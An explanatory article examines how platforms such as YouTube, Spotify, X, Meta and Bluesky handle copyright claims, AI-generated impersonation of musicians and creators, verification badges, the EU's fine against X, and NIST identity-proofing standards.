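"In the Pines", one of the disputed songs, dates back to at least the 1870s. The claims looked absurd to many people because nobody owns its words or tune any more, but a recording has a copyright separate from the song's. In the United States, a recording's copyright typically lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

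Anyone is therefore free to sing "In the Pines," but Campbell can own her recording of it and someone else can own Nirvana's. YouTube can't reject every claim that names a folk song, because the claimant may own a recording of it. If Murphy Rider's files matched Campbell's performances, the right claimed through them belonged to Campbell.

Content ID is also poor at detecting when a composition has entered the public domain. YouTube doesn't ask rights holders when the copyright on a composition they claim expires, so they are supposed to update the entry themselves. If they don't, the error usually remains until a user who knows enough copyright law objects.

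### What happens when the uploader objects

An uploader can dispute a Content ID claim without going to court. The claimant then has 30 days to respond before the claim expires. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, which gives the claimant seven more days to respond. To maintain the claim after an appeal, the claimant must file a formal copyright removal request. If the request succeeds, YouTube removes the video and puts a strike on the uploader's channel. YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue during the dispute and the appeal, then pays it to the winner.

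A claim stands on the claimant's word until the uploader objects, and then lapses if the claimant doesn't respond. This should work well against a fraudster who files hundreds of claims and ignores the objections. It works less well for a musician who doesn't understand the notice, or who earns too little from the video to risk a strike.

A removal request can put the uploader in a worse position from the start, as Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, found in October 2026. During the pandemic, she had recorded 50 seconds of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko". Her YouTube upload gained 125,000 views in four years, and a company selling packs of sound samples had already agreed to pay her royalties for using her voice. Then a firm called Media Nov Records filed a copyright strike, and YouTube took the recording down. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through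 Copyright Hell*, reports that the firm claims to have existed since 1996 but was founded in 2025, years after Shokin made the recording.

Shokin had the original recordings and her history with the sample company, which is good proof of continuity. She filed two counter-notices, which are formal objections to a removal request. YouTube refused both, telling her the second time, "It's unclear to us whether you have a valid reason." It advised her to contact the firm, which did not answer her. By November 17 the firm had withdrawn its claim and her recording was back on YouTube, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). As in Campbell's case, the dispute ended because the claimant's side backed down, and no one is known to have ruled on the evidence.

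### What Vydia's error rate leaves out

Defending Vydia, LaManna said that 0.02% of the more than 6 million claims it had filed through Content ID were found to be invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, a rate he said "by industry standards is like amazing."

An invalid claim can enter this count only if someone looks into it, usually because an uploader has disputed it. According to YouTube's Transparency Report, users disputed 0.51% of roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, and 67% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour. About 8.5 million claims, or 0.34% of the total, therefore failed.

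Vydia's rate is about one seventeenth of YouTube's average. At the average rate, about 20,000 of its 6 million claims would have been defeated, instead of 1,200. Perhaps Vydia is much more careful than other claimants. Or perhaps it doesn't count claims that it dropped or allowed to lapse, because nobody "found" them invalid. LaManna's figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

Neither rate includes false claims that nobody disputed. If 1% of Vydia's undisputed claims were false, that would be about 60,000 false claims, fifty times the number it reports. Many uploaders don't object because they know the claim is right, so the true rate could be far lower than 1%. To estimate it, Vydia or YouTube could take a random sample of undisputed claims and ask each claimant for evidence of ownership.

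### Spotify's review step and its changed default

In March 2026 Spotify began testing Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists review a release before it appears under their name. Music Business Worldwide's *Amid rise of AI deepfakes, Spotify to let artists vet releases* quotes the company as saying that easily made AI tracks had worsened the problem of music appearing on the wrong artist's profile. Campbell was sceptical but said she would be curious to try the tool.

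The first version of Spotify's protection put the burden on the uploader's side. If an artist turned it on and then ignored a release that needed approval, Spotify would not list her as an artist on it. Spotify later reversed this. Under the newer instructions, a release she ignores goes live as scheduled with her name on it, and she has up to 28 days after the release date to remove herself.

On November 17, 2026, Spotify opened Artist Profile Protection to all artists. Houghton (2026) explains in *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* that the tool remains opt-in, and that even artists who opt in must act to stop a release unless they also choose an advanced setting. That setting restores the original rule, which holds releases until the artist approves them. It also comes with an artist key, a private code the artist can give to trusted distributors so that their deliveries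 skip the review.

Spotify worked with thousands of artists during the test to avoid disrupting release schedules, which probably explains the reversal. When a musician puts out a song every month, nearly every delivery is genuine, and a missed approval could spoil a release date. Almost any new song from a band that has been silent for ten years is suspect, and a short delay would do little harm. The stricter rule suits the silent band better, but its members are less likely to log in and choose it. Blaze Foley is dead, so someone acting for him would have to choose it.

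Even the strict setting would have solved only part of Campbell's problem, because it controls what appears on her own profile. The fake that survived had moved to a different profile with the same name, and she would still have to report it to get it removed.

### Badges for human artists, and fingerprints at upload

Spotify has also introduced a badge, "Verified by Spotify", for profiles that pass its review. Spotify looks for steady listener activity, compliance with its rules, and signs of a real artist such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social accounts. Profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists were not eligible at launch. Spotify says the badge covers more than 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for, most of them independent.

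Artists don't have to send Spotify a passport, and concert dates are harder to invent than a profile picture. But Spotify generally reviews a profile only after it reaches a threshold of listener activity, although the company may make exceptions for artists of cultural importance. A little-known singer may therefore lack the badge only because few people listen to her. If listeners learn to treat a missing badge as a warning, they will distrust her for a reason that has nothing to do with her identity.

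A second badge, "AI Persona", marks AI profiles that pose as human artists. Spotify planned to start showing it in mid-September 2026, and let uploaders declare such profiles from August, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Someone who wants to pass as Murphy Campbell has no reason to declare anything. The badge also applies to a whole profile, so it is poorly suited to flagging a single fake song on a real singer's page.

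Some distributors now check recordings before sending them to streaming services. On April 2, 2026, SoundOn, TikTok's distribution service, announced that it would use audio fingerprinting from ACRCloud to intercept unauthorised uploads. Musicians don't have to turn this on, but it can recognise only recordings already in its database. Campbell's were not in the databases LaManna checked. If she registered them, such a check could catch an exact copy of her singing. It could easily miss the January covers, because a cloned voice singing the same ballad is a different recording.

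### Guitarists whose videos came back with another face

Sophie Burrell, a British guitarist, was scrolling through TikTok when she recognised her own room, guitar and movements in a video where an AI-generated woman had replaced her. Impersonators used the face of Sophie Lloyd, who has toured with the musician MGK. She told Guitar World, in *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements*, that she had received dozens of emails from people who believed they had been talking to her on video calls for months. Some had lost large sums of money.

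Burrell went public after social media platforms failed to act. Larissa Liveir, a Brazilian guitarist with the same problem, said TikTok often found nothing wrong with accounts that used her name and photographs. Both women had good evidence, but the copies stayed up by default. Murphy Rider's false claim paid out at once because a Content ID claim takes effect automatically, while an ordinary report has no effect until the platform agrees with it.

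The two guitarists would also need different evidence. Lloyd can point to her face, and YouTube now offers to search for copies of people's faces if they enrol. A search for Burrell's face would find nothing because the copier removed it, so she would have to show that the room, the guitar and the movements came from her earlier video.

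## YouTube's likeness detection, which asks the person copied to enrol

YouTube's likeness detection searches new videos for the faces of people who have enrolled in it. When it finds what looks like an AI copy, the person can ask YouTube to take the video down. YouTube built the system with the Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and compares it to Content ID, the copyright system a stranger used to claim Murphy Campbell's videos. Content ID can redirect money automatically when it finds a match, but likeness detection doesn't remove videos automatically.

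### From a selfie video to a list of matches

A creator enrols through YouTube Studio, the site where she manages her channel. She agrees to a biometric search, photographs a government identity document and records a short video of her face. Rijo (2026) reports in *Likeness detection* that this check can take up to five days. YouTube then makes a face template, a mathematical description of her face that software can compare with other faces. It also uses images of her face from videos she has uploaded.

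The system scans each new upload once. It has to examine every face it finds, including children's, but YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that match nobody enrolled. It does not scan older videos, so if someone enrols because she has just discovered a fake, that video will never appear in her list and she has to report it herself.

Possible matches go into a list that she can filter by views or by the size of the uploader's channel. For each video, she can ask for removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if it reuses her own footage, or archive the match. The video stays up if she archives the match or never opens the list. Some matches are genuine clips of her, which YouTube will not remove under its privacy rules.

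### What the reviewers weigh

When an enrolled person asks for removal, YouTube fills in her legal name and may show its reviewers a still from her selfie video so they can recognise her. Someone who has not enrolled can use YouTube's web form, *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*. It requires her legal name, timestamps, an explanation of how AI or another tool altered her appearance or actions, and a description that distinguishes her from others in the video. Supporting evidence is optional. She must state that she believes the complaint in good faith, and she can lose her account for filing a false one. This burden of production is light compared with that of the draft federal Rule 901(c), which would require evidence of fabrication.

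YouTube then considers six factors. It checks whether the content is altered or synthetic, whether the uploader labelled it as such, whether others can identify the person, and whether the content is realistic. It also considers whether the content is parody or satire or has other public interest value, and whether it shows a well-known person doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or political candidate.

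YouTube doesn't give the factors fixed weights. A realistic, unlabelled video of a senator endorsing a candidate should be a clear case for removal, and a crude, labelled impression of the same senator should probably stay. Realistic satire with a label is harder to judge, because some factors favour the senator and others favour the satirist. Adding a label helps viewers but doesn't give the uploader permission to use someone's face.

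A person who recognises herself in a video may still fail YouTube's identification test if nobody else could recognise her. YouTube may also give the uploader time to edit or remove the video before it reviews the complaint. When it introduced these rules in June 2024, that period could be 48 hours, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. That is reasonable for an uploader who made an honest mistake, but a fake posted the day before an election could do most of its damage in that time.

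Normally only the person copied or their legal representative may file a privacy complaint. YouTube makes exceptions for vulnerable people and those without internet access, and it lets parents complain for their children and close relatives complain for someone who has died. But children cannot enrol in likeness detection, and the dead cannot be enrolled because the process requires a selfie video, so in both cases families have to find the copies themselves.

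Viewers can still report a fake under YouTube's *Impersonation policy*, which prohibits using an AI likeness or voice to falsely suggest that someone owns or authorised a channel, or that a famous person is endorsing a product. A fan can therefore report a channel posing as a singer, but cannot make a privacy complaint on the singer's behalf.

### What the uploader has to show

Since August 2026 a complaint can also lead to a likeness claim, which appears alongside copyright claims in the uploader's account and can block the video completely. The uploader may leave the claim in place or dispute it. PPC Land (2026) lists four grounds for a dispute, each needing different evidence.

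| Ground for the dispute | Evidence an uploader might offer | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person gave explicit consent | A signed release or verified written permission | An informal agreement may leave no record |
| The video is parody, satire or in the public interest | The context, and an explanation of what the video is commenting on | The reviewer has to make an editorial judgement |
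| Nobody altered the video or made it with AI | The original camera file, or a longer unedited recording | Someone who received the clip from a witness may have neither |
| The person does not appear in the video | The name or other footage of the person who does | A lookalike may not want to identify himself |

If YouTube blocks a video before weighing the complaint, the default favours the complainant and the uploader has to get it restored, whereas a dispute that follows a review is closer to an appeal. YouTube more likely reviews the complaint first, because it announced the August changes as a clearer way to display restrictions, with no change in policy. But it has not disclosed whether a person reviews every dispute or how many disputes succeed.

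The third ground is especially important for genuine footage of public officials, who can now enrol. An official who dislikes a real recording could call it a deepfake, and the uploader might have no original file to rebut the claim. YouTube's reviewers would then have to decide whether the video is real, which most people and many detectors cannot do reliably. The threat of losing an account should deter some false claims, but it is less likely to deter a politician who could plausibly say he was mistaken.

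A wrongful likeness claim does less damage than some other platform errors. Social Media Today quotes YouTube as saying that a claim "will not negatively impact your channel's overall standing, health, or features." YouTube also offers no revenue sharing for likeness claims, so the stranger who claimed Campbell's videos would have earned nothing directly from this system. A competitor might still want to block a video in the week it would earn the most.

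### Why the person copied has to hand over her face

To enrol, the person copied gives YouTube an identity document and a video of her face. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose synthetic content, but they can post her likeness without first proving that she agreed. An uploader needs evidence of consent only if somebody challenges the video.

TechRadar reports that creators dislike the identity document requirement. Privacy advocates warn that the system could make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). According to Biometric Update, experts quoted by CNBC objected that Google's general privacy policy allows the company to use public content, including biometric information, to help train AI models.

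YouTube replies that it does not use the data people provide for likeness detection to train Google's generative models without their consent. People can tick a separate, optional checkbox to let YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve the detection system. The company told CNBC it had no plans to change the privacy policy but was considering clearer wording in the product. It also pointed out that the tool is optional and "does require a visual reference to work."

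That last point justifies the face template, since software needs a record of a face to search for it. YouTube requires an identity document for a different reason, to prevent fraud and abuse. Without this kind of check, an impostor could enrol a guitarist's face as his own and ask YouTube to remove her real videos. The sellers who got Instagram accounts banned with false impersonation reports could probably misuse enrolment in this way.

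YouTube says it reviews removal requests because it has to balance privacy against public interest and newsworthiness. Automatic removal would let a politician suppress satire by enrolling. Asking every uploader for a signed release would also be excessive, because most videos of people are genuine and a news crew cannot get a release from everyone in a crowd. YouTube could instead ask for evidence of consent only after its system finds a probable AI copy of an enrolled person. That would spare ordinary uploaders, but satirists would need a way to defend their videos without showing consent.

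YouTube keeps an enrolled person's selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after she last signs in, and each sign-in restarts that period. It deletes them if she turns the feature off. Google also stores information from her identity document in her payments profile, where she can delete it.

Someone unwilling to provide biometric data can still use the complaint form, but she has to find the fakes herself. On the form, YouTube promises not to give her name to the uploader without her consent. But YouTube announced in August that uploaders would see who filed a likeness claim and whose likeness the system detected. If it displays legal names, the change could reveal the identities of performers who use stage names.

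### Who can enrol, and whether the search covers voices

YouTube announced the project in December 2024 and named its first creator testers in April 2025, including MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. That October it began opening the tool to the YouTube Partner Program, whose members can earn money from their videos. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that people could already request the removal of AI fakes and that the new technology would "scale that protection."

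On March 10, 2026, YouTube extended the tool to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not name the participants, even when reporters asked about President Trump. In April it opened the tool to talent agencies, management companies and the celebrities they represent. Those celebrities can enrol without a channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May YouTube began opening the tool to all eligible adults, although it remains experimental and unavailable in some countries.

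Voice coverage is newer and less complete than face coverage. In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would add voice matching to make its face matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). It aims to add speaking voices later in 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). More accurate face matching would not necessarily find a cloned voice played over a photograph of a landscape.

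On December 4 YouTube began giving artists and their representatives a separate tool that searches for AI-generated content simulating a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can request removal of a match or leave it up (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The tool could find covers like the AI versions of Campbell's songs. People whose speaking voices have been cloned can already complain under the privacy rules, but they generally have to find the recording first.

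### What the low number of removal requests can show

Hanif said in March 2026 that creators had requested very few removals because most matches were "fairly benign", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). This is plausible because a creator may enjoy a fan's edit or welcome the attention it brings, and the matches also include genuine clips of her.

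The number of requests does not measure how many harmful fakes the system misses, and a worse detector can make the matches look more benign. Suppose that in one month people upload 100 harmful fakes of enrolled creators, and the system also finds 2,000 harmless videos. If it finds 90 of the fakes and the creators object to 80% of those, YouTube receives 72 requests, or about 3.4% of all matches. If it finds only 10 fakes and the creators object at the same rate, YouTube receives eight requests, or about 0.4% of matches.

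YouTube has not published the system's accuracy, its false positive rate or the number of videos it has removed, as eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* points out. The false positive rate would show how many flagged videos are not AI copies. The miss rate, the share of AI copies that go unflagged, matters more to someone relying on the system. YouTube could estimate it by making test fakes of consenting creators and counting how many the system finds. Complaints from enrolled people about fakes the system missed would give only a minimum count, since many other fakes go unnoticed.

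Hanif's statement also came before YouTube opened the tool to all adults. Established creators may have staff to review matches, and many of those matches may be harmless fan videos. Someone whose former partner has made a fake of her has a different problem, so results from MrBeast's channel are little guide to how well the tool would work for her.

### Paige Davis, whose video came back with another face

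The creator Paige Davis learned from a friend and a follower that someone had reposted her video with an AI-generated face. "Literally all she did was change the face," Davis says in Tom's Guide's *Inside the dark market stealing real identities online*. The copy kept Davis's voice, body, outfit, background and seatbelt.

Tom's Guide doesn't name the platform, so the case doesn't show how YouTube would have handled her complaint. But a search for her face would miss the copy, as it would for the guitarist Sophie Burrell. If the new face didn't belong to a real person, no other enrolled person would receive a match either. A search for speaking voices might find the video, but only if it worked independently of the face match.

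Thousands of Davis's followers reported the copy. Within 48 hours the platform rejected every report, saying that the AI woman did not violate its community standards. A few days later it removed the video, then restored it after another 48 hours. It removed the video permanently only after Davis filed an intellectual property claim. The form took 20 minutes and required government identification, timestamps and formal legal language.

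Rejecting the reports may have been reasonable. Followers can organise a false campaign as easily as an honest one, and a thousand people repeating what a creator told them add little independent evidence. But the platform could have compared the disputed clip with Davis's original and checked which appeared first. Her identification helped show that she was the person making the claim, but the original video was much better evidence that the other clip was a copy.

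Davis might have had a good privacy complaint on YouTube even without a face match. YouTube's examples of altered content include replacing one person's face with another's, and its rules allow a person to be identified by voice as well as by image. Her friend and follower had recognised her, which would help show that she was identifiable. But a reviewer might think that a video with a stranger's face no longer showed Davis's likeness. If she owned the original footage, a copyright request would avoid that argument.

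Others have had the same problem. Fortune (2024) reported that someone calling herself Elizabeth Reid put another face on videos by a creator named Suarez and made money from the following they attracted. Viewers recognised the background because Suarez had filmed most of her videos in her parents' home. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real womens bodies* describes an Instagram account, "Sophie Skye", that took many of its videos from a model with 607,000 Instagram followers.

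### Reports on TikTok and Instagram

TikTok was testing its own tool for detecting and reporting AI likenesses in July 2026, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026). A creator without access to such a tool has to find the copy, or hear about it from someone else, and then persuade TikTok to act, which the guitarist Larissa Liveir found difficult.

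Even a famous person may struggle to get a fake removed from Instagram. The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth* reports that in October 2026 the actor publicly questioned why Instagram allowed an AI account to use her identity. The fake had attracted a couple of hundred thousand likes. Goth's face is well known, so it seems unlikely that Instagram allowed the account because it had difficulty recognising her.

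Both platforms have also acted against copying that a face search could miss. *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reports that both took steps in June 2026 to remove AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent. A rule based on copied content would suit Davis better than one based on her face, because she could prove her case by putting the two videos side by side.

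## X's paid checkmark and the European Union's fine

Most people who come across an impostor online see a name, a photograph and perhaps a verification badge, but never a complaint or an identity document. The badge is a small mark showing that the platform has checked something about the account, and viewers can safely conclude only as much as that check supports. X, formerly Twitter, changed what it checked in 2022 but kept the badge almost the same.

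### From notable accounts to paying subscribers

Twitter introduced its blue checkmark in 2009, after people impersonated celebrities on the site. To qualify, an account had to be active, notable and authentic. Twitter confirmed that the account belonged to the person or organisation named on it, contacting them if necessary, and withheld the badge if there wasn't enough proof.

Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, and on November 9 the company began selling the checkmark to subscribers for $7.99 a month. Impostors soon had badges on accounts posing as Donald Trump, LeBron James, the games company Valve and the drug maker Eli Lilly. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended the feature after two days. When it returned in December, subscribers needed a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old. The following April, Twitter began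 withdrawing the old badges from anyone who did not pay.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the checks that remained. Software compares a new subscriber's name and picture with those of accounts that already have a badge, and a reviewer looks for signs of impersonation. The Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that reviewers spent an average of at most 53 seconds on each account if they worked 40 hours a week, or 79 seconds if they worked 60, assuming they did nothing else. That may be enough time to notice an account posing as Eli Lilly, but it is not enough to find out who runs an account, especially when subscribers do not have to send an identity document.

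X has therefore reversed the default. It now gives paying subscribers the badge unless it notices a problem, and anyone who is impersonated has to find and report the impostors X misses.

*Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, gives the example of a fan who finds ten accounts in an actor's name. If one is genuine, the odds that any given account is genuine are 1 to 9. If 90% of genuine actors but only 0.1% of impostors have a badge, a badge raises the odds to 100 to 1. If the badge comes with a paid subscription, and half of genuine actors and 5% of impostors subscribe, it raises the odds only to 10 to 9, a probability of 53%. The figures are invented, but they show how a small number of paying impostors can make a badge nearly useless to the fan.

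Charging for badges has some value against spam. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that raising the cost of each account could deter some financially motivated spammers. At $7.99 each, a thousand badged bots would cost about $8,000 a month. But a fraudster with one convincing profile needs only one subscription, and a government trying to influence an election could easily afford the fees.

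### What the Commission found deceptive

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found three breaches: the deceptive badge, an advertising archive that was hard to search, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The badge accounted for €45 million of the fine, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deception and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches.

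Article 25 of the Act bars platforms from designing an interface that deceives people or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, so X could lawfully have sold subscriptions to people whose identity it had never checked. In the Commission's view, X broke Article 25 by placing Twitter's old badge beside these subscribers' names and displaying the words "This account is verified" to anyone who clicked on it.

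The Commission relied partly on a 2023 study by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the checkmark still required proof of identity. X disputed the value of that survey and argued that people generally knew about the change. But X had acknowledged in its own risk assessment that some users might mistake a subscriber's checkmark for an identity check. It also told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the checkmark. X's explanation of the checkmark was on a help page, three clicks away from the posts where it appeared.

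X also argued that the old scheme had shortcomings and that any verification system makes mistakes. Both points are fair, but they do not answer the main objection, which is that X could follow its new procedure perfectly and still not know who someone was. Twitter's staff could make mistakes under the old scheme, but they were trying to confirm the person's identity.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who released the decision in January 2026, called the fine an attack on free speech. They pointed to one of the Commission's examples, a badged account in the name of Donald Duck. It is a weak example of deception, and the Commission accepted that readers might see through some fictitious accounts. The Commission was more concerned about a foreign government using a badge to pass off an invented person as an ordinary citizen. X could comply with the finding about the badge by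 no longer implying that it had checked who was behind an account, without deleting the invented person's posts or learning anyone's name.

### "Premium" instead of "verified"

In June 2025, before the fine, X began showing users a prominent disclaimer about what the checkmark meant, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk tries to avoid EU wrath* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *European Commission slaps X with €120 million fine* reports that Musk called for the EU to be abolished after the fine. X appealed in February 2026 but also proposed changes to the checkmark, and the Commission confirmed in March that it had received the proposal.

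In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), X now calls badge holders "Premium" users. Its help page says the checkmark "does not mean that the account has been ID verified" and calls the new arrangement "business as usual." Subscribers can choose a separate identity check. Anyone who changes their name, photograph or handle loses the badge until X reviews the account again. This should make it harder to copy the Instagram ban sellers, who turned a verified account into a replica of their target's.

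The new word corrects a false statement, but the familiar blue symbol remains. X or the Commission could find out whether it still misleads people by repeating the 2023 survey with European users. The action plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 does not settle this question, because it deals with advertising and access for researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

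The appeal was still before the EU's General Court in September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes the department's complaint that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction." If the judges accepted that argument, X could win without a ruling on whether the checkmark deceived anyone.

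### Pseudonyms, invented people and a test for humans

X lets people use pseudonyms. Its *Misleading and deceptive identities policy*, published in April 2023, treated an account as impersonation if it misused at least two elements of someone's identity, such as the name and the photograph. The policy said that sharing only a name with someone did not break the rules. The Indianapolis lawyer Mark Zuckerberg could have cited this rule if someone had reported him only for his name. X might wait for a report from the person portrayed before acting, and it could demand government identification before reinstating a suspended account.

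The same policy forbade using a computer-generated face to pose as someone who does not exist. X's later rules, *Authenticity* (2025), prohibit manufactured identities used for "disruptive or deceptive behavior" and give AI-generated profile photographs as an example. It is somewhat unclear whether this covers a pseudonymous writer who uses a generated portrait for privacy, since she may not mean to deceive readers about anything except her appearance. A drawing would be safer because nobody would mistake it for a photograph of her.

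X gives parody accounts clearer instructions. They must have a parody label, a different picture from the original's, and a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of the name and in the profile description. A viewer should be able to recognise the parody without opening the profile. X can also check these features more easily than it can judge the owner's intentions.

In October 2026 X added a test for accounts that its systems flag as possible bots. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that the user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. X plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead. Once X flags an account, its holder must prove she is real, but she does not have to give her name.

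Face ID and Touch ID check a person's face or fingerprint against the one stored on the device. The app receives only the result, not the person's identity. This protects pseudonymous users, but it also means someone running fifty automated accounts might pass the test for each of them. Even a selfie video shows only that a person was available when X asked, since software could have written every earlier post and could write the next one.

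The test may be most useful as a quick way for real people to correct X's mistakes. In March 2026 a bug in a new spam filter falsely flagged accounts for about 12 hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. Users had complained of vague suspension notices and instantly rejected appeals. For them, a selfie or a fingerprint would have been much easier than an appeal, if X accepted the result. People who could not or would not take the test would still need another route, and in the EU they would have the Act's complaint procedures.

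### What Meta and Bluesky check instead

Meta Verified, Meta's paid subscription, requires a government photo ID, so it gives a viewer better reason than X's checkmark does to believe the name on an account. It still would not tell a viewer which Mark Zuckerberg runs Facebook, because the lawyer with that name also has a genuine ID.

In July 2026 Meta also launched Facebook Verified, a free badge based on a video selfie. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Smith, 2026) describes it as an attempt to tackle scammers who use generative AI. But *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge* (Babbs and Stewardson, 2026) argues that Meta seems to compare two likenesses the user provided, without checking them against an independent record of identity. Meta has not explained how it would stop someone from supplying a synthetic face for both, and it has not published a limit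 on how many accounts one face can verify. Babbs and Stewardson write for Clean Up the Internet, a British group that campaigns for stronger verification. Their criticisms rest on the little Meta has published, so the company may have safeguards it has not described.

The social network Bluesky instead let users verify their accounts with internet domains. A user who controls a domain can make it her account name by adding a short record to the domain's settings, which Bluesky then looks up. A newspaper can give its reporters account names that end in its web address, so readers who know the address can connect the accounts to the newspaper without seeing anyone's identity documents.

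In April 2025 Bluesky added blue checks. It awards some directly, and organisations it trusts, such as the New York Times, award others. Clicking a check shows who granted it. An employer is often better placed than a platform to know whether an account belongs to one of its reporters. A freelancer may have nobody to vouch for her, although she can still buy a domain.

| Design | What the account holder provides | What a viewer can conclude | What remains uncertain |
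|---|---|---|---|
| X Premium checkmark | A fee, a phone number and a complete profile | Someone pays for the account, and X has not noticed a deception | Who that person is |
| Meta Verified | A fee and a government photo ID | Meta has checked the holder against an official identity | Which person of that name it is |
| Facebook Verified | A video selfie | The selfie resembles another likeness that the user supplied | Whether the name is true and the face real |
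| Bluesky domain name | Control of an internet domain | Whoever controls the domain has linked it to the account | Who controls an unfamiliar domain |
| Bluesky check from an outside verifier | Whatever evidence the verifier wants | A named organisation vouches for the account | How carefully it checked |

A domain can also help prove continuity. If a novelist has used the same website for ten years under a pen name, linking it to her account is good evidence that the same person runs both. The link becomes worthless as evidence if she lets the domain expire and a stranger buys it. A lookalike address with one changed letter can also fool readers, so the method works best for people and organisations whose websites are already well known.

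### People without a badge

Musk described Twitter's old arrangement as a "lords & peasants system." It did give well-known people a privilege, but viewers could infer little from a missing badge because most users were not eligible for one. Once everyone can get a badge, viewers may start to wonder why someone doesn't have one.

How suspicious readers should be of an account without a badge depends on how many real people have one. Suppose 5% of accounts belong to impostors and no impostor can get a badge. If 10% of real people have badges, an account without one has a 5.5% chance of belonging to an impostor, hardly more than the original 5%. If 90% of real people have them, the chance rises to about 34%. Each new badge makes the real people without one look slightly more suspicious, even though they have done nothing differently. A badge that impostors can easily buy avoids this problem,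 but only because it is such weak evidence that an account is real.

Platforms can also directly penalise people without badges. X ranks paying subscribers' replies above other people's, and BEUC objects that this gives scammers extra reach for as little as $3 a month. That appears to be the price of X's Basic tier, which promotes replies but does not include the checkmark, available only in more expensive tiers. Still, an honest person who does not pay may find her correction ranked below the scam it corrects.

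In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer identity verification and to let adults filter out unverified users. The regulator, Ofcom, consulted until October 2 on how platforms should do this. Babbs and Stewardson think Facebook Verified would arguably satisfy much of the draft guidance, though probably not its reliability requirement. If Ofcom accepted a check that weak, the filter could admit a scammer with a synthetic face and hide a real person who declined to send a selfie.

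A missing badge matters more when an account makes a claim that the badge could support. An unbadged account offering refunds in a travel company's name deserves suspicion. "Anonymous Joe", the Commission's example of a pseudonymous user, has not claimed a legal identity to check. Platforms could warn viewers only about unverified accounts that appear to represent a known person or business.

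## The US identity-proofing standard and the real people it may turn away

YouTube has not published the accuracy of its likeness detection, and Meta has disclosed little about how reliably its video selfies catch impostors. The US government's standard for identity proofing (checking a claimed legal identity) limits both false acceptances and false rejections. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version, SP 800-63A-4, in July 2025.

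*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for any organisation that proofs identities, whether an agency or an outside provider. Federal agencies must follow these requirements, except in national security systems, and private companies may choose to. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) traces the agencies' obligation to a 2019 White House memo. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2024 that 21 of 24 major agencies used Login.gov, a shared sign-in service, for identity proofing. Even a low error rate in Login.gov's proofing could shut many people out of government services.

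The standard requires providers to meet most of its error limits, but it only recommends much of the help for people who are wrongly rejected.

### Three steps and three levels

Suppose the Indianapolis lawyer Mark Zuckerberg applied to a provider that follows the standard. The first step, resolution, is to work out which Mark Zuckerberg he claims to be. The provider collects details such as his date of birth and address, and a government-issued number, such as his driving licence number.

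In the second step, validation, the provider checks that the licence is genuine and compares his details with a reliable source, such as the state's motor vehicle records. In the third, verification, it checks that the state issued the licence to him, often by comparing a selfie with the licence photograph. It can't rely on questions about his past, because a thief may know the answers. If he passes, the provider enrols him and sends him a notice.

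The standard has three assurance levels:

- Level 1 requires one piece of evidence, and comparing faces is optional.
- Level 2 requires either one document of the strongest kind, such as a passport with a chip, or two weaker ones. At least one of the two must carry a photograph or other biometric and come from an issuer under public oversight.
- Level 3 requires the same evidence as Level 2, but the applicant must attend in person or at a supervised kiosk, and the provider keeps a biometric sample.

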